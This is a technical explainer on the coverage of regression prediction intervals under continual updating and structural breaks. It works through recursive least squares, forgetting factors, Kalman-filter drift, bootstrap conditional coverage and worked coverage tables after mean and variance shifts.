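# Do 95% Prediction Intervals from Continually Updated Regressions Keep Their Coverage Through Structural Breaks?

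## What a 95% prediction interval promises

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future outcome with a given probability. For example, an economist might give a point forecast of 1.3% for next quarter's growth, with a 95% prediction interval from −2.6% to 5.2%. The range matters because decisions depend on how wrong the forecast could be. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes a sales manager who asks for a single demand figure but still has to weigh the risk of unsold stock against the risk of unmet orders.

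Many prediction intervals come from a regression, an equation fitted to past data that relates the variable being forecast to a few predictors. Forecasters often refit the equation whenever a new figure arrives. The width of the interval depends on how far past outcomes deviated from the equation and on how precisely the data determine its coefficients. Both are measured from past data, so the 95% holds only if the future resembles the past. Chatfield reports that analysts typically find more than 5% of outcomes outside their 95% intervals. Possible reasons include errors that are not normally distributed, a wrongly chosen model, and a process that changes, as many economic series did after the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war.

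### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A prediction interval is a range for a single future value, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a regression coefficient or an economy's average growth rate. The two can differ greatly in width.

Suppose quarterly growth varies independently around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a forecaster has 207 quarters of data. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is the sample average plus or minus about 0.27 points, while the 95% prediction interval for next quarter's growth is the sample average plus or minus 3.9 points. With four times as much data, the confidence interval would shrink by half, to about 0.14 points either side, but the prediction interval would still be 3.9 points either side, because more data improve the estimate of the mean without reducing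 the uncertainty about next quarter's shock.

The same holds in a regression with predictors. Uncertainty in the coefficients widens the prediction interval, but in a long sample most of the width comes from the shocks.

The 95% probability also applies to each quarter's interval separately. Chatfield warns that if a forecaster publishes four such intervals, one for each quarter of the coming year, the chance that at least one fails is much greater than 5%. If the misses were independent, it would be about 19%.

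### Forecasting quarter by quarter

The running example is a regression for US growth from Hansen (2012), *Time Series and Forecasting Lecture 3 Forecast Intervals, Multi-Step Forecasting*. It relates quarterly GDP growth to the previous quarter's growth, two yield spreads (gaps between interest rates), housing starts and building permits. From 207 observations, Hansen obtains a point forecast of 1.31% and an 80% interval from −1.07% to 3.8%. These figures imply that the forecast error has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With normally distributed errors, the 95% interval would run from about −2.6% to 5.2%.

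The limits are estimates. When Hansen instead uses quantile regression, which fits the lower and upper limits directly, the 80% interval runs from −1.8% to 4.0%, about a fifth wider.

Sequential forecasting repeats this exercise as the data come in. At the end of a quarter the forecaster fits the equation to the data so far, inserts the latest values of the predictors and publishes an interval for the next quarter. Some weeks after that quarter ends, the statistical office publishes the growth figure. The forecaster records a hit if the figure lies inside the interval and a miss if it lies outside, adds the new observation to the data, re-estimates the coefficients and the error variance, and issues the next interval. (The formulas for the update come later.)

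The record tests the method only if each interval was fixed before its outcome arrived, because coefficients chosen to fit a set of observations tend to fit those observations better than new ones. Chatfield cites neural networks fitted to a well-known series of airline data. The standard deviation of their one-step errors was about twice as large on new observations as on the data used for fitting.

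### Nominal, empirical and conditional coverage

"95%" can refer to three quantities. Nominal coverage is the stated probability. Empirical coverage is the share of past outcomes that fell inside their intervals. Conditional coverage is the probability that the next interval contains its outcome, given everything known when the forecaster issues it.

Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, keeps them apart with a notation that is useful here. Let $Z_t$ equal 1 if the interval for quarter $t$ misses and 0 if it hits, and let $\nu_t$ be the probability of a miss in quarter $t$ given all the data up to quarter $t-1$. Then

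$$\text{empirical coverage} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Z_t, \qquad \text{conditional coverage in quarter } t = 1 - \nu_t .$$

Anyone can compute the hit rate from the record. Nobody can observe the probability of a hit in a given quarter, because each quarter supplies only one outcome, and a hit is likely whether that probability is 95% or 70%. Yet users of the forecast would most like to know this probability, and Hansen uses it to define an interval forecast, conditional on the information available at the time.

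Good empirical coverage can hide bad conditional coverage. Here are two invented records of 60 quarters each, where a dot marks a hit and M a miss:

```
A  .......M.. .......... ......M... .......... ....M..... ..........
B  .......... .......... .......... ....MMM... .......... ..........
```

Both records have 57 hits out of 60, exactly 95%. In record A the misses are scattered and look like bad luck. In record B they fall in three consecutive quarters, and only five of the eight intervals from quarter 33 to quarter 40 contained the outcome. The running average barely reflects this cluster. It is 100% before the first miss, falls to 92% after the third, and climbs back to 95% by the end.

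Three misses in a row can happen by chance, so record B does not prove that anything was wrong. But a mix of good and bad conditions can easily produce such a record. Suppose an interval covers 98% of outcomes in ordinary quarters and 68% in the one quarter in ten when the economy is in trouble. Its average coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, but it is too narrow in the troubled quarters, when people are most likely to consult it.

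Forecasters have long known about this problem. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most earlier work checked only the overall share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals, and proposed a framework for judging intervals conditionally. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) repeats the objection for newer methods, many of which reach the right average coverage with intervals that stay the same width however hard a case is to predict.

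The effect is large in real data. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (Cho and Matteson, 2026) examined 80% intervals that three large pretrained forecasting models produced for daily bike rentals. Coverage over blocks of 100 consecutive forecasts rose and fell with the seasons, dropping below 60% in some periods. Errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks. Averaging also hid differences between kinds of series in a simulation study, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026). Averaged over nine artificial processes, the 80% intervals of Google's TimesFM-3 model covered between 80% and 83% of outcomes at every series length tried, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%. Neither result concerns a refitted regression with 95% intervals, but averaging can hide poor coverage in the same way for any method. Misses are rarer at 95%, so a period of poor coverage takes longer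 to notice.

### Structural breaks, outliers and large shocks

One way for conditional coverage to go wrong is a structural break, which Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with Breaks*, define as a permanent change in the parameters of a model. To see which parameters might change, take the growth regression with a single predictor, in a form that Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, use:

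$$y_t = \theta + \beta\,(z_{t-1} - \kappa) + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $y_t$ is growth, $\theta$ is its mean, $z_{t-1}$ is last quarter's value of the predictor, $\kappa$ is the predictor's mean, $\beta$ is the slope of growth on last quarter's predictor, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

A change in $\theta$ is a location shift. If mean growth falls from 3% to 1%, forecasts from the old equation will be 2 percentage points too high on average. Castle and colleagues show that this bias persists until the forecaster's estimate of the mean changes.

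A change in the slope $\beta$ has a subtler effect. If the means of growth and of the predictor don't change, the forecasts remain right on average and only the variance of their errors rises. The extra error in any one quarter is the change in slope multiplied by the predictor's distance from its mean, so it is negligible when the predictor is near its mean but can be serious when, for example, housing permits have collapsed.

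If $\sigma^2$ changes, the forecast stays properly centred but the interval has the wrong width. Cho and Matteson model the change as a permanent increase, at some date, in a scale factor that multiplies the errors.

Whether a break has occurred depends partly on the equation. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, point out that a model with extra terms that switch on at the right date has constant parameters throughout, and so has no break. Such terms can help explain past data, but to use them a forecaster would have to know the date and size of the change beforehand.

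Two other events can look like a break when they happen. An outlier is a single aberrant observation, perhaps caused by a strike or a recording error, after which the series carries on as before. An ordinary large shock is an unlucky draw of $\varepsilon_t$ from a process that has not changed. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 2 points, growth will be at least 4 points below the forecast about once in 44 quarters, or eleven years. A 95% interval allows for such misses, so one of them gives no reason to change the model.

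Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, classify unusual events by how they affect later observations. The table applies their patterns to a quarter in which growth is 4 points too low, assuming that 0.3 of any surprise carries over to the next quarter through the lagged growth term. The temporary change is multiplied by 0.7 each quarter, the value Chen and Liu recommend.

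| Event | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off outlier | −4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large shock, carried over by lagged growth | −4.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Temporary change | −4.0 | −2.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Location shift | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

All four rows are identical in the first quarter. Chen and Liu show algebraically that, at the last observation in a series, the estimated size of an event equals the latest residual under all four of their types, so the data cannot show which type it is. A slope change or a jump in the error variance could also have produced the −4. The forecaster must still issue the next interval now, and the right interval differs from row to row.

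A recession may be a run of bad shocks from a process that has always produced recessions now and then, or it may bring a lasting fall in mean growth, a new relationship between growth and its predictors, or a period of larger errors in both directions. Several of these can happen at once. Castle and colleagues blame breaks for the severe failure of UK GDP forecasts in the recession that began in 2008. Unemployment remained easy to forecast, which suggests to them that its relationship with GDP had changed.

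They reached that judgement years later. Location shifts seldom appear as a neat step, because their effects take time to work through the economy. Standard break tests also need observations on both sides of the suspected date, typically 5% to 15% of the sample at each end. With 207 quarters of data, the wait is between two and a half and almost eight years.

### The next interval and the long run

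So we can ask both whether the next interval from a continually updated regression has a 95% probability of containing its outcome and whether, over many quarters, 95% of outcomes fall inside their intervals.

If the answer to the first question is yes in every quarter, the answer to the second is also yes, apart from chance variation that fades as the record grows. But a yes to the second does not imply a yes to the first. A forecaster could achieve 95% coverage in the long run with uninformative forecasts, by issuing an interval from minus infinity to infinity in nineteen quarters out of twenty and a single implausible number in the twentieth.

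The first question is also much harder to answer with a guarantee. Fang proves that without assumptions about how the process may shift, no method that issues intervals of finite width can guarantee the stated coverage for every one of them. The forecaster sets each interval before the outcome arrives, and an unforeseen shift in that quarter can push the outcome arbitrarily far outside it. But one such miss has little effect on a long average, and a forecaster can widen later intervals as misses accumulate, so the long-run share can still be guaranteed.

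## Computing the interval as the regression is updated

The standard formula for a regression's prediction interval gives exactly 95% coverage if the coefficients and the variance of the shocks never change and the shocks are independent and normally distributed.

### The textbook interval

With several predictors, it is easiest to write the regression as

$$y_t = x_t'\beta + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is a column containing a 1 for the intercept and the predictor values known before quarter $t$, $\beta$ is the column of true coefficients, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock with variance $\sigma^2$. The matrix $X$ has the $n$ past rows $x_t'$, and the column $y$ has the past growth figures. Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared residuals, gives the estimates $b = (X'X)^{-1}X'y$.

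Substituting $X\beta + \varepsilon$ for $y$ shows that $b - \beta = (X'X)^{-1}X'\varepsilon$. The error in the coefficients is therefore a weighted sum of past shocks, with covariance $\sigma^2 (X'X)^{-1}$. If next quarter's predictors are $x$, the forecast is $x'b$ and its error is

$$y_{n+1} - x'b = \varepsilon_{n+1} - x'(b-\beta).$$

The shock term has variance $\sigma^2$ and the coefficient term has variance $\sigma^2 x'(X'X)^{-1}x$. The new shock is independent of the old ones, so the variances add. The forecaster doesn't know $\sigma^2$ and replaces it with $s^2$, the residual sum of squares divided by $n-k$, where $k$ is the number of coefficients. Because $s^2$ is itself uncertain, the multiplier comes from the t distribution with $n-k$ degrees of freedom, whose tails are slightly heavier than the normal's:

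$$x'b \;\pm\; t_{0.975,\,n-k}\,\sqrt{s^2\left(1 + x'(X'X)^{-1}x\right)} .$$

In the growth regression from Hansen's lecture, $n$ is 207 and $k$ is 6. The average of $x'(X'X)^{-1}x$ over the quarters in the sample equals $k/n$, here 0.029, so the coefficient term typically widens the interval by 1.4%. With $s$ equal to 2 percentage points, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 4.0 points, compared with 3.9 if the coefficients were known. If unusual predictors made the coefficient term five times its average, the half-width would be 4.2 points.

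Chatfield notes that the effect of estimating the coefficients shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but may matter in samples of fewer than about 50 observations. Using the t quantile instead of the normal one makes little difference with more than about 20 observations.

The formula is exact only when the predictors do not depend on past shocks. One predictor in the growth regression is last quarter's growth, which depends on them, so the formula is an approximation here, though a close one with 207 observations.

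### Updating one quarter at a time

Recursive least squares updates the regression each quarter using only the previous estimates and the new observation, and it gives the same estimates as refitting the whole regression. Let $P_t$ be $(X'X)^{-1}$ after $t$ quarters. Engineers often call $P_t$ the covariance matrix, although the coefficient covariance is $s^2P_t$.

Schlor, Solowjow and Trimpe (2022), in *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning*, a paper on detecting changes in controlled machinery, set out the updates. With a single variable to forecast, and with $e_t = y_t - x_t'b_{t-1}$ for the forecast error, they are

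$$g_t = \frac{P_{t-1}x_t}{1 + x_t'P_{t-1}x_t}, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + g_t e_t, \qquad P_t = P_{t-1} - g_t x_t'P_{t-1}.$$

The gain $g_t$ is the amount by which each coefficient moves per point of forecast error. The interval also needs $s^2$. If $R_t$ is the residual sum of squares, then

$$R_t = R_{t-1} + \frac{e_t^2}{1 + x_t'P_{t-1}x_t}, \qquad s_t^2 = \frac{R_t}{t-k}.$$

Here is one update by hand, for an invented regression of growth on an intercept and building permits, with permits measured as a deviation from their average. After 20 quarters the intercept is 2, the slope is 0.5, and $s^2$ is 4, so $R$ is 4 × 18 = 72. The squared permit deviations sum to 80, which gives

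$$P_{20} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/20 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/80 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.0125 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Permits are now at −4, two standard deviations below average. The forecast is 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0. The coefficient term is 0.05 + 16 × 0.0125 = 0.25, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is √(4 × 1.25) = 2.24. The t quantile with 18 degrees of freedom is 2.10, so the interval runs from −4.7% to 4.7%.

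Suppose growth then comes in at −5%, a miss. The gain is (0.05, −0.05) / 1.25 = (0.04, −0.04). Multiplying by the error of −5 and adding the result to the old coefficients gives an intercept of 1.8 and a slope of 0.7. The residual sum of squares rises by 25 / 1.25 = 20 to 92, and $s^2$ becomes 92 / 19 = 4.84. The new matrix is

$$P_{21} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.048 & 0.002 \\ 0.002 & 0.0105 \end{pmatrix}.$$

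If permits stay at −4, the next forecast is 1.8 − 2.8 = −1, and the interval runs from −6.0% to 4.0%. The table compares this forecast and interval with those that would have resulted if growth had matched the previous forecast.

| | Before the update | After growth of 0% (hit) | After growth of −5% (miss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with permits at −4 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Coefficient term $x'Px$ | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
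| $s^2$ | 4.00 | 3.79 | 4.84 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 4.70 | 4.46 | 5.05 |

### Misses change only the variance estimate

The coefficient term fell from 0.25 to 0.20 after both outcomes. Inverting the update for $P$ shows why:

$$P_t^{-1} = P_{t-1}^{-1} + x_t x_t' .$$

The outcome $y_t$ does not appear in the update of $P$. The values of the predictors determine how much information each quarter adds about the coefficients, and this amount is the same whether the forecast was perfect or ten points out. That is correct if the coefficients are constant, because a large error then reflects only a large shock. After a break, $P$ keeps shrinking as it would have without one, and only $s^2$ can widen the interval.

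In a long sample $s^2$ moves slowly too. With 207 quarters, six coefficients and $s$ equal to 2, a forecast error of −5 points raises $s^2$ from 4.0 to 4.1 and widens the next interval by about 1%. (The next section follows what this does to coverage after a break.)

The growth regression includes last quarter's growth among its predictors, so a collapse in growth enters $x$ a quarter later and makes the predictors unusual. In a regression with lagged growth as its only predictor and 207 observations, growth four standard deviations below its mean would widen the next interval by about 4%. The interval would widen for this reason even if the forecaster had predicted the collapse exactly.

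The gain shrinks along with $P$. Schlor and colleagues observe that recursive least squares eventually "loses its adaptivity and stops updating". For a regression with only an intercept, the gain is $1/t$, so after 207 quarters a forecast error of 5 points moves the estimated mean by 0.02 points.

### Forgetting old observations

To keep the gain from vanishing, a forecaster can weight each squared residual by $\lambda^a$, where $a$ is its age in quarters and $\lambda$ is a forgetting factor just below 1. Schlor and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.99 as the typical range. At 0.95, a 20-quarter-old observation has 36% of the weight of the latest one. Bruce, Goel and Bernstein (2020), in *Convergence and Consistency of Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting*, state the standard updates, which for a single forecast variable become

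$$g_t = \frac{P_{t-1}x_t}{\lambda + x_t'P_{t-1}x_t}, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + g_t e_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(P_{t-1} - g_t x_t'P_{t-1}\right).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ recovers the earlier version. In inverse form, which *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) uses, the update for $P$ is

$$P_t^{-1} = \lambda P_{t-1}^{-1} + x_t x_t' .$$

Old information now decays as new information arrives, so $P$ levels off instead of shrinking to zero. The outcome still doesn't enter the update for $P$, so with a constant $\lambda$ a miss has no effect on $P$. Bruce and colleagues propose a version in which the user can change the forgetting factor at each step in response to the latest residual, and doing so makes $P$ depend on forecast errors.

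The simplest case is a regression with only an intercept, where $x_t = 1$. In the long run, $P^{-1} = \lambda P^{-1} + 1$, so $P = 1-\lambda$. A forecaster who puts this value of $P$ into the interval formula takes the variance of the estimated mean to be $(1-\lambda)\sigma^2$.

If the mean really is constant, that is too high. The estimate is a weighted average of past observations,

$$b_t = (1-\lambda)\left(y_t + \lambda y_{t-1} + \lambda^2 y_{t-2} + \dots\right),$$

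and the variance of a weighted average of independent observations depends on the squares of the weights:

$$\operatorname{var}(b_t) = \sigma^2(1-\lambda)^2\left(1 + \lambda^2 + \lambda^4 + \dots\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1-\lambda^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the recursion gives a variance factor of 0.05, while the true factor is 0.0256, about half as large. Bruce and colleagues treat the general case with predictors, where the variance of the estimated coefficients has a different formula from the one for $P$. They prove that with a constant $\lambda$ below 1 this variance never falls to zero, however long the series, so the estimates keep fluctuating around the true coefficients.

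The factor $1-\lambda$ would be right if the coefficients were constant and older observations were noisier. Schlor and colleagues show that forgetting is equivalent to assuming this. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the shock in a 20-quarter-old observation would need 2.8 times the variance of the latest shock. If all the shocks have the same variance, discounting older observations wastes data, but the estimate is still more precise than $P$ implies.

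For one-quarter-ahead intervals the discrepancy hardly matters, because the shock term accounts for most of the forecast variance. Variance factors of 1.05 and 1.0256 give widths that differ by 1.2%. The estimate of $\sigma^2$ matters more. If the forecaster applies the same weights to the squared residuals, $s^2$ is about as uncertain as it would be from 39 equally weighted observations, so the multiplier should be about 2.02 instead of 1.96, but $s^2$ also responds faster to new errors. If $s^2$ is 4, a forecast error of −5 points raises it to about 5.0 and widens the next interval by 12%, compared with 1% when all 207 quarters count equally.

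Forgetting can also make the interval far too wide. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) describes "covariance windup", in which parts of $P$ may grow without limit. This happens when a predictor stops varying, because the old information about its coefficient decays and no new information replaces it. Suppose a quarterly regression includes a variable for strikes that stays at zero for ten years. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the computed variance of its coefficient grows almost eightfold over those 40 quarters. The interval looks normal while the variable is zero, then becomes much wider at the next strike.

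### Letting the coefficients drift

An alternative is to build change into the model. Schlor and colleagues describe a version in which every coefficient follows a random walk, moving each quarter by a random step:

$$\beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad y_t = x_t'\beta_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

The steps $\eta_t$ have mean zero and covariance $Q$. The Kalman filter, a standard recursive method for estimating quantities that change over time, then gives the best estimates of the current coefficients. Let $V_t$ be the coefficient covariance after quarter $t$, in the units of the data. Each quarter the forecaster first adds the variance of the step,

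$$V_{t|t-1} = V_{t-1} + Q,$$

then computes the variance of the forecast error and the interval,

$$F_t = \sigma^2 + x_t'V_{t|t-1}x_t, \qquad x_t'b_{t-1} \pm 1.96\sqrt{F_t},$$

and, once the outcome is known, updates the coefficients and their covariance:

$$K_t = \frac{V_{t|t-1}x_t}{F_t}, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + K_t e_t, \qquad V_t = V_{t|t-1} - K_t x_t'V_{t|t-1}.$$

With $Q = 0$ these are the ordinary updates. A positive $Q$ keeps the uncertainty about the coefficients from shrinking to zero. In a regression with only an intercept and $\sigma = 2$, a random step with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points per quarter gives a long-run gain of 0.05, the same as a forgetting factor of 0.95, so the point forecasts are identical. The variance of next quarter's mean around its estimate is then $0.0526\,\sigma^2$, close to the $0.05\,\sigma^2$ from the forgetting recursion. As the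 multiple of $\sigma^2$ in this variance, $1-\lambda$ is nearly twice too large for a constant mean but almost exactly right for one that drifts at this rate.

Drift of this size adds little to the interval, whose half-width is 4.02 points, compared with 3.92 for a known constant mean. A sudden 2-point fall in mean growth would equal about twenty standard deviations of the quarterly step. Because the random-walk model spreads change evenly over time, it gives such a fall almost no probability.

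Misses do not affect $V_t$ either, because its recursion contains the predictors, $Q$, and $\sigma^2$, but no outcomes. Schlor and colleagues take the variance of the disturbances as known, so forecast errors do not affect the interval's width throughout the updating. The width can respond to them only if $\sigma^2$ or $Q$ is re-estimated as the data come in.

### Coverage varies with the sample

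Even when every assumption holds, the 95% coverage is an average over all the samples the forecaster might have drawn. In *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, Zhang and Politis (2021) asked how often the coverage conditional on the observed sample reaches the nominal level.

They began with the textbook interval, normal shocks and a known $\sigma^2$. Let $h$ be the coefficient term $x'(X'X)^{-1}x$, and let $\delta$ be the error in the forecast due to the estimated coefficients, divided by $\sigma$. For a 95% interval their approximation works out as

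$$\text{conditional coverage} \approx 0.95 + 0.115\,(h - \delta^2).$$

Across samples, $\delta$ has mean zero and variance $h$. Coverage is therefore at least 95% when the estimation error is within one standard deviation of zero, which happens in about 68% of samples. In the rest, coverage is below 95%, though usually not by much. With $h = 0.029$, as in the growth regression, an estimation error of two standard deviations lowers coverage only to 94%. Chance error in $s^2$ has an effect of similar size. In a sample of 207, $s$ can easily be 5% too low, which also lowers coverage to about 94%.

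Zhang and Politis then studied the residual bootstrap, which does not rely on the normal distribution. The forecaster builds artificial samples by drawing at random from the regression's residuals, refits the equation to each sample, and sets the interval's width from the spread of the simulated forecast errors. They proved that in large samples the conditional coverage of these intervals is below the nominal level about half the time. In smaller samples, coverage is below that level more often. The table gives their simulation results for a regression with 15 coefficients and normal errors.

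| Observations | Bootstrap: coverage at the lower quartile of samples | Bootstrap: samples with at least 95% coverage | Same, with leave-one-out residuals | Same, with Zhang and Politis's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.8% | 14.3% | 87.1% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 19.3% | 80.2% | 90.9% |
| 400 | 93.6% | 34.4% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| 1,600 | 94.4% | 44.3% | 55.3% | 84.4% |

The results are poor in small samples largely because least squares fits part of the noise, which makes the residuals smaller than the true shocks. With 50 observations and 15 coefficients, the average squared residual is only 70% of $\sigma^2$. The textbook formula corrects for this by dividing by $n-k$. Another remedy, shown in the fourth column, is to compute each residual from a regression fitted without that observation. In the last column, Zhang and Politis widen the interval so that it reaches 95% coverage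 in a chosen share of samples, here 85%. With 50 observations, this often makes the interval much too wide, and three-quarters of the corrected intervals cover more than 98% of outcomes.

With 207 observations and six coefficients, luck of this kind might cost a percentage point or two.

### What else the formula leaves out

The shocks may not be normally distributed. Chatfield mentions heavy tails, perhaps due to occasional outliers, and asymmetry, which is common in economic series that grow steadily and cannot be negative. Taking logarithms often removes the asymmetry, and an interval for the logarithm keeps its coverage when the forecaster converts the limits back to the original units.

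Another option is to replace the t quantiles with quantiles of the residuals. In Hansen's growth regression, the 10% and 90% quantiles of the rescaled residuals are −1.18 and 1.26, compared with −1.28 and 1.28 for a normal distribution. Hansen considers this method reasonably accurate with 100 or more observations. That may be optimistic for a 95% interval, because each limit depends on the outer 2.5% of the residuals, or about five in a sample of 207.

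Residual quantiles alone don't account for error in the coefficients. Hansen (2006), in *Interval Forecasts and Parameter Uncertainty*, allows for this error by scaling the interval's endpoints by a factor that depends on how precisely the data determine them. The shocks can have any distribution but must be independent of the predictors, so the adjustment doesn't help if, for example, shocks are larger when housing permits have collapsed.

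Shocks may also be correlated across quarters. Suppose 0.3 of each shock carries over to the next quarter. After a shock of −5 points, the next shock has an expected value of −1.5, so an interval of plus or minus 3.9 points around a forecast that ignores this carryover has only about a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Average coverage can still be 95%, because coverage exceeds 95% after small shocks. Chatfield recommends checking that the residuals are approximately uncorrelated before using the formula.

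The choice of model is potentially a much larger problem. If a forecaster tries many sets of predictors and keeps the one that fits best, the fit looks better than it is, and $s^2$ is too small. The formula does not account for this selection. Chatfield cites an exercise by the statistician David Draper, who assessed ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models often disagreed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the overall uncertainty to what remains after a model is selected, but analysts normally count only that part.

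Tashman (2018) warns in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models* that intervals from regressions on explanatory variables are especially likely to be too narrow. Chatfield lists one possible reason, which is that the forecaster may have to forecast the predictors too. The growth regression does not have this problem when forecasting one quarter ahead, because all its predictors are already known.

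### Where the 71% to 87% figure comes from

*Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post by the statistician Rob Hyndman on Hyndsight, puts the actual coverage of nominal 95% intervals at between 71% and 87%. This range is specifically for exponential smoothing, a family of methods that forecast a series from its own past, giving older values less weight. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2002) obtained it in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* by checking intervals against outcomes held back from the fitting. According to the 2000 working paper by Hyndman and colleagues, the data came from two large forecasting contests, the M-competition and the M3-competition. Gardner's review *Exponential Smoothing* notes that the 2002 paper's intervals were too narrow on both collections.

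The simplest exponential smoothing method gives the same point forecasts as a regression with only an intercept and a forgetting factor. But the intervals in the 2002 paper come from different formulas, and its models have no outside predictors. Hyndman says time-series intervals generally account only for random error, not for uncertainty about the parameters, the choice of model or whether the process will continue as before. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) points out that the textbook regression interval does include parameter uncertainty.

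Ignoring parameter uncertainty can greatly reduce coverage at long horizons. Hyndman's post has an example with 50 observations of a series that drifts by a constant amount plus noise, projected 40 steps ahead. Ignoring the error in the estimated drift lowers coverage from 95% to 94.8% at one step ahead, but to about 85% at 40 steps, because the error accumulates.

At short horizons, the error from estimating the coefficients is far too small to explain the shortfall. If forecast errors are normal, coverage of 71% to 87% means that their standard deviation was between 1.3 and 1.9 times what the intervals implied. In the growth regression, estimating the coefficients multiplies that standard deviation by 1.014. An earlier study of 1,001 series, *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition*, also suggests that the intervals fail mainly outside the fitted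 sample. For most series, horizons and methods, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical level during fitting but much higher in forecasting. Neither study separates the effect of choosing a poor model from the effect of a change in the process.

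## How a break changes coverage, forecast by forecast

In a long sample, estimation error lowers a 95% interval's coverage by a percentage point or two, while a break can lower it by eighty. The loss depends on which parameter changes, how much it changes, and how many observations have arrived since the break.

### The first forecast after the break

Take a regression with only an intercept, and suppose the forecaster has so much data that the mean $\theta$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the shocks are known almost exactly. The 95% interval is $\theta \pm 1.96\sigma$. Just after the forecaster issues it, the mean rises by $\delta$ standard deviations, so growth will be $\theta + \delta\sigma + \varepsilon$. This lies inside the interval if $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is between $-1.96-\delta$ and $1.96-\delta$. With normal shocks,

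$$\text{coverage} = \Phi(1.96-\delta) - \Phi(-1.96-\delta),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A fall in the mean has the same effect as a rise of the same size.

If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation of the shocks changes by a factor of $k$, the interval covers a fraction $2\Phi(1.96/k) - 1$ of outcomes.

| Change | Coverage of the first 95% interval |
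|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 0.5 standard deviations | 92% |
| Mean shifts by 1 | 83% |
| Mean shifts by 2 | 48% |
| Mean shifts by 3 | 15% |
| Standard deviation rises by half | 81% |
| Standard deviation doubles | 67% |
| Standard deviation halves | 99.99% |

In the growth example, $\sigma$ is 2 percentage points, so a permanent fall in mean growth from 3% to 1% is a shift of one standard deviation. Such a fall would matter greatly to an economy, but an interval issued just before it would still contain the outcome five times in six.

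When the mean shifts by $\delta$ old standard deviations and the standard deviation is multiplied by $k$, coverage is $\Phi((1.96-\delta)/k) - \Phi((-1.96-\delta)/k)$. If the mean shifts by one old standard deviation and the standard deviation doubles, coverage is 61%, which is lower than after either change alone. If the mean shifts by three and the standard deviation doubles, coverage is 29%, compared with 15% for the shift alone, because the larger shocks sometimes bring an outcome back into the interval.

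### Recovery with an expanding window

Suppose the forecaster goes on re-estimating the mean each quarter from all the data, which now consist of $n$ observations from before the break and $m$ from after it. The estimate has moved only the fraction $m/(n+m)$ of the way to the new mean. In units of $\sigma$, the forecast is still too low by

$$b = \frac{\delta n}{n+m}.$$

The residuals have grown too. The old observations lie on average $\delta m/(n+m)$ below the estimated mean and the new ones $\delta n/(n+m)$ above it. Averaging the squares of these distances and adding the variance of the shocks gives the residual variance

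$$s^2 = 1 + \frac{n(\delta m)^2 + m(\delta n)^2}{(n+m)^3} = 1 + \frac{\delta^2 nm}{(n+m)^2}.$$

Updating therefore widens the interval and moves its centre towards the new mean. Coverage becomes $\Phi(1.96s - b) - \Phi(-1.96s - b)$.

With $n = 100$ and a shift of three standard deviations, the bias after ten new observations is 300/110 = 2.73. The residual variance is 1 + 9 × 1,000/12,100 = 1.74, so $s$ is 1.32 and the half-width is 2.59. The upper limit is still 0.14 standard deviations below the new mean, so coverage is 44%.

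The table repeats this for other dates, smaller shifts, and a doubling of the standard deviation. Bias and half-width are in units of the pre-break standard deviation.

| New observations | Bias, shift of 3 | Half-width, shift of 3 | Coverage, shift of 3 | Coverage, shift of 2 | Coverage, shift of 1 | Coverage, standard deviation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.96 | 15% | 48% | 83% | 67% |
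| 5 | 2.86 | 2.33 | 30% | 59% | 85% | 71% |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.59 | 44% | 67% | 87% | 73% |
| 20 | 2.50 | 2.94 | 67% | 78% | 89% | 77% |
| 50 | 2.00 | 3.39 | 92% | 91% | 93% | 83% |
| 100 | 1.50 | 3.53 | 98% | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 3.39 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 91% |

These figures are calculated with the estimates set equal to their expected values and without the variance of the estimated mean. Including that variance would widen the interval by less than 1%.

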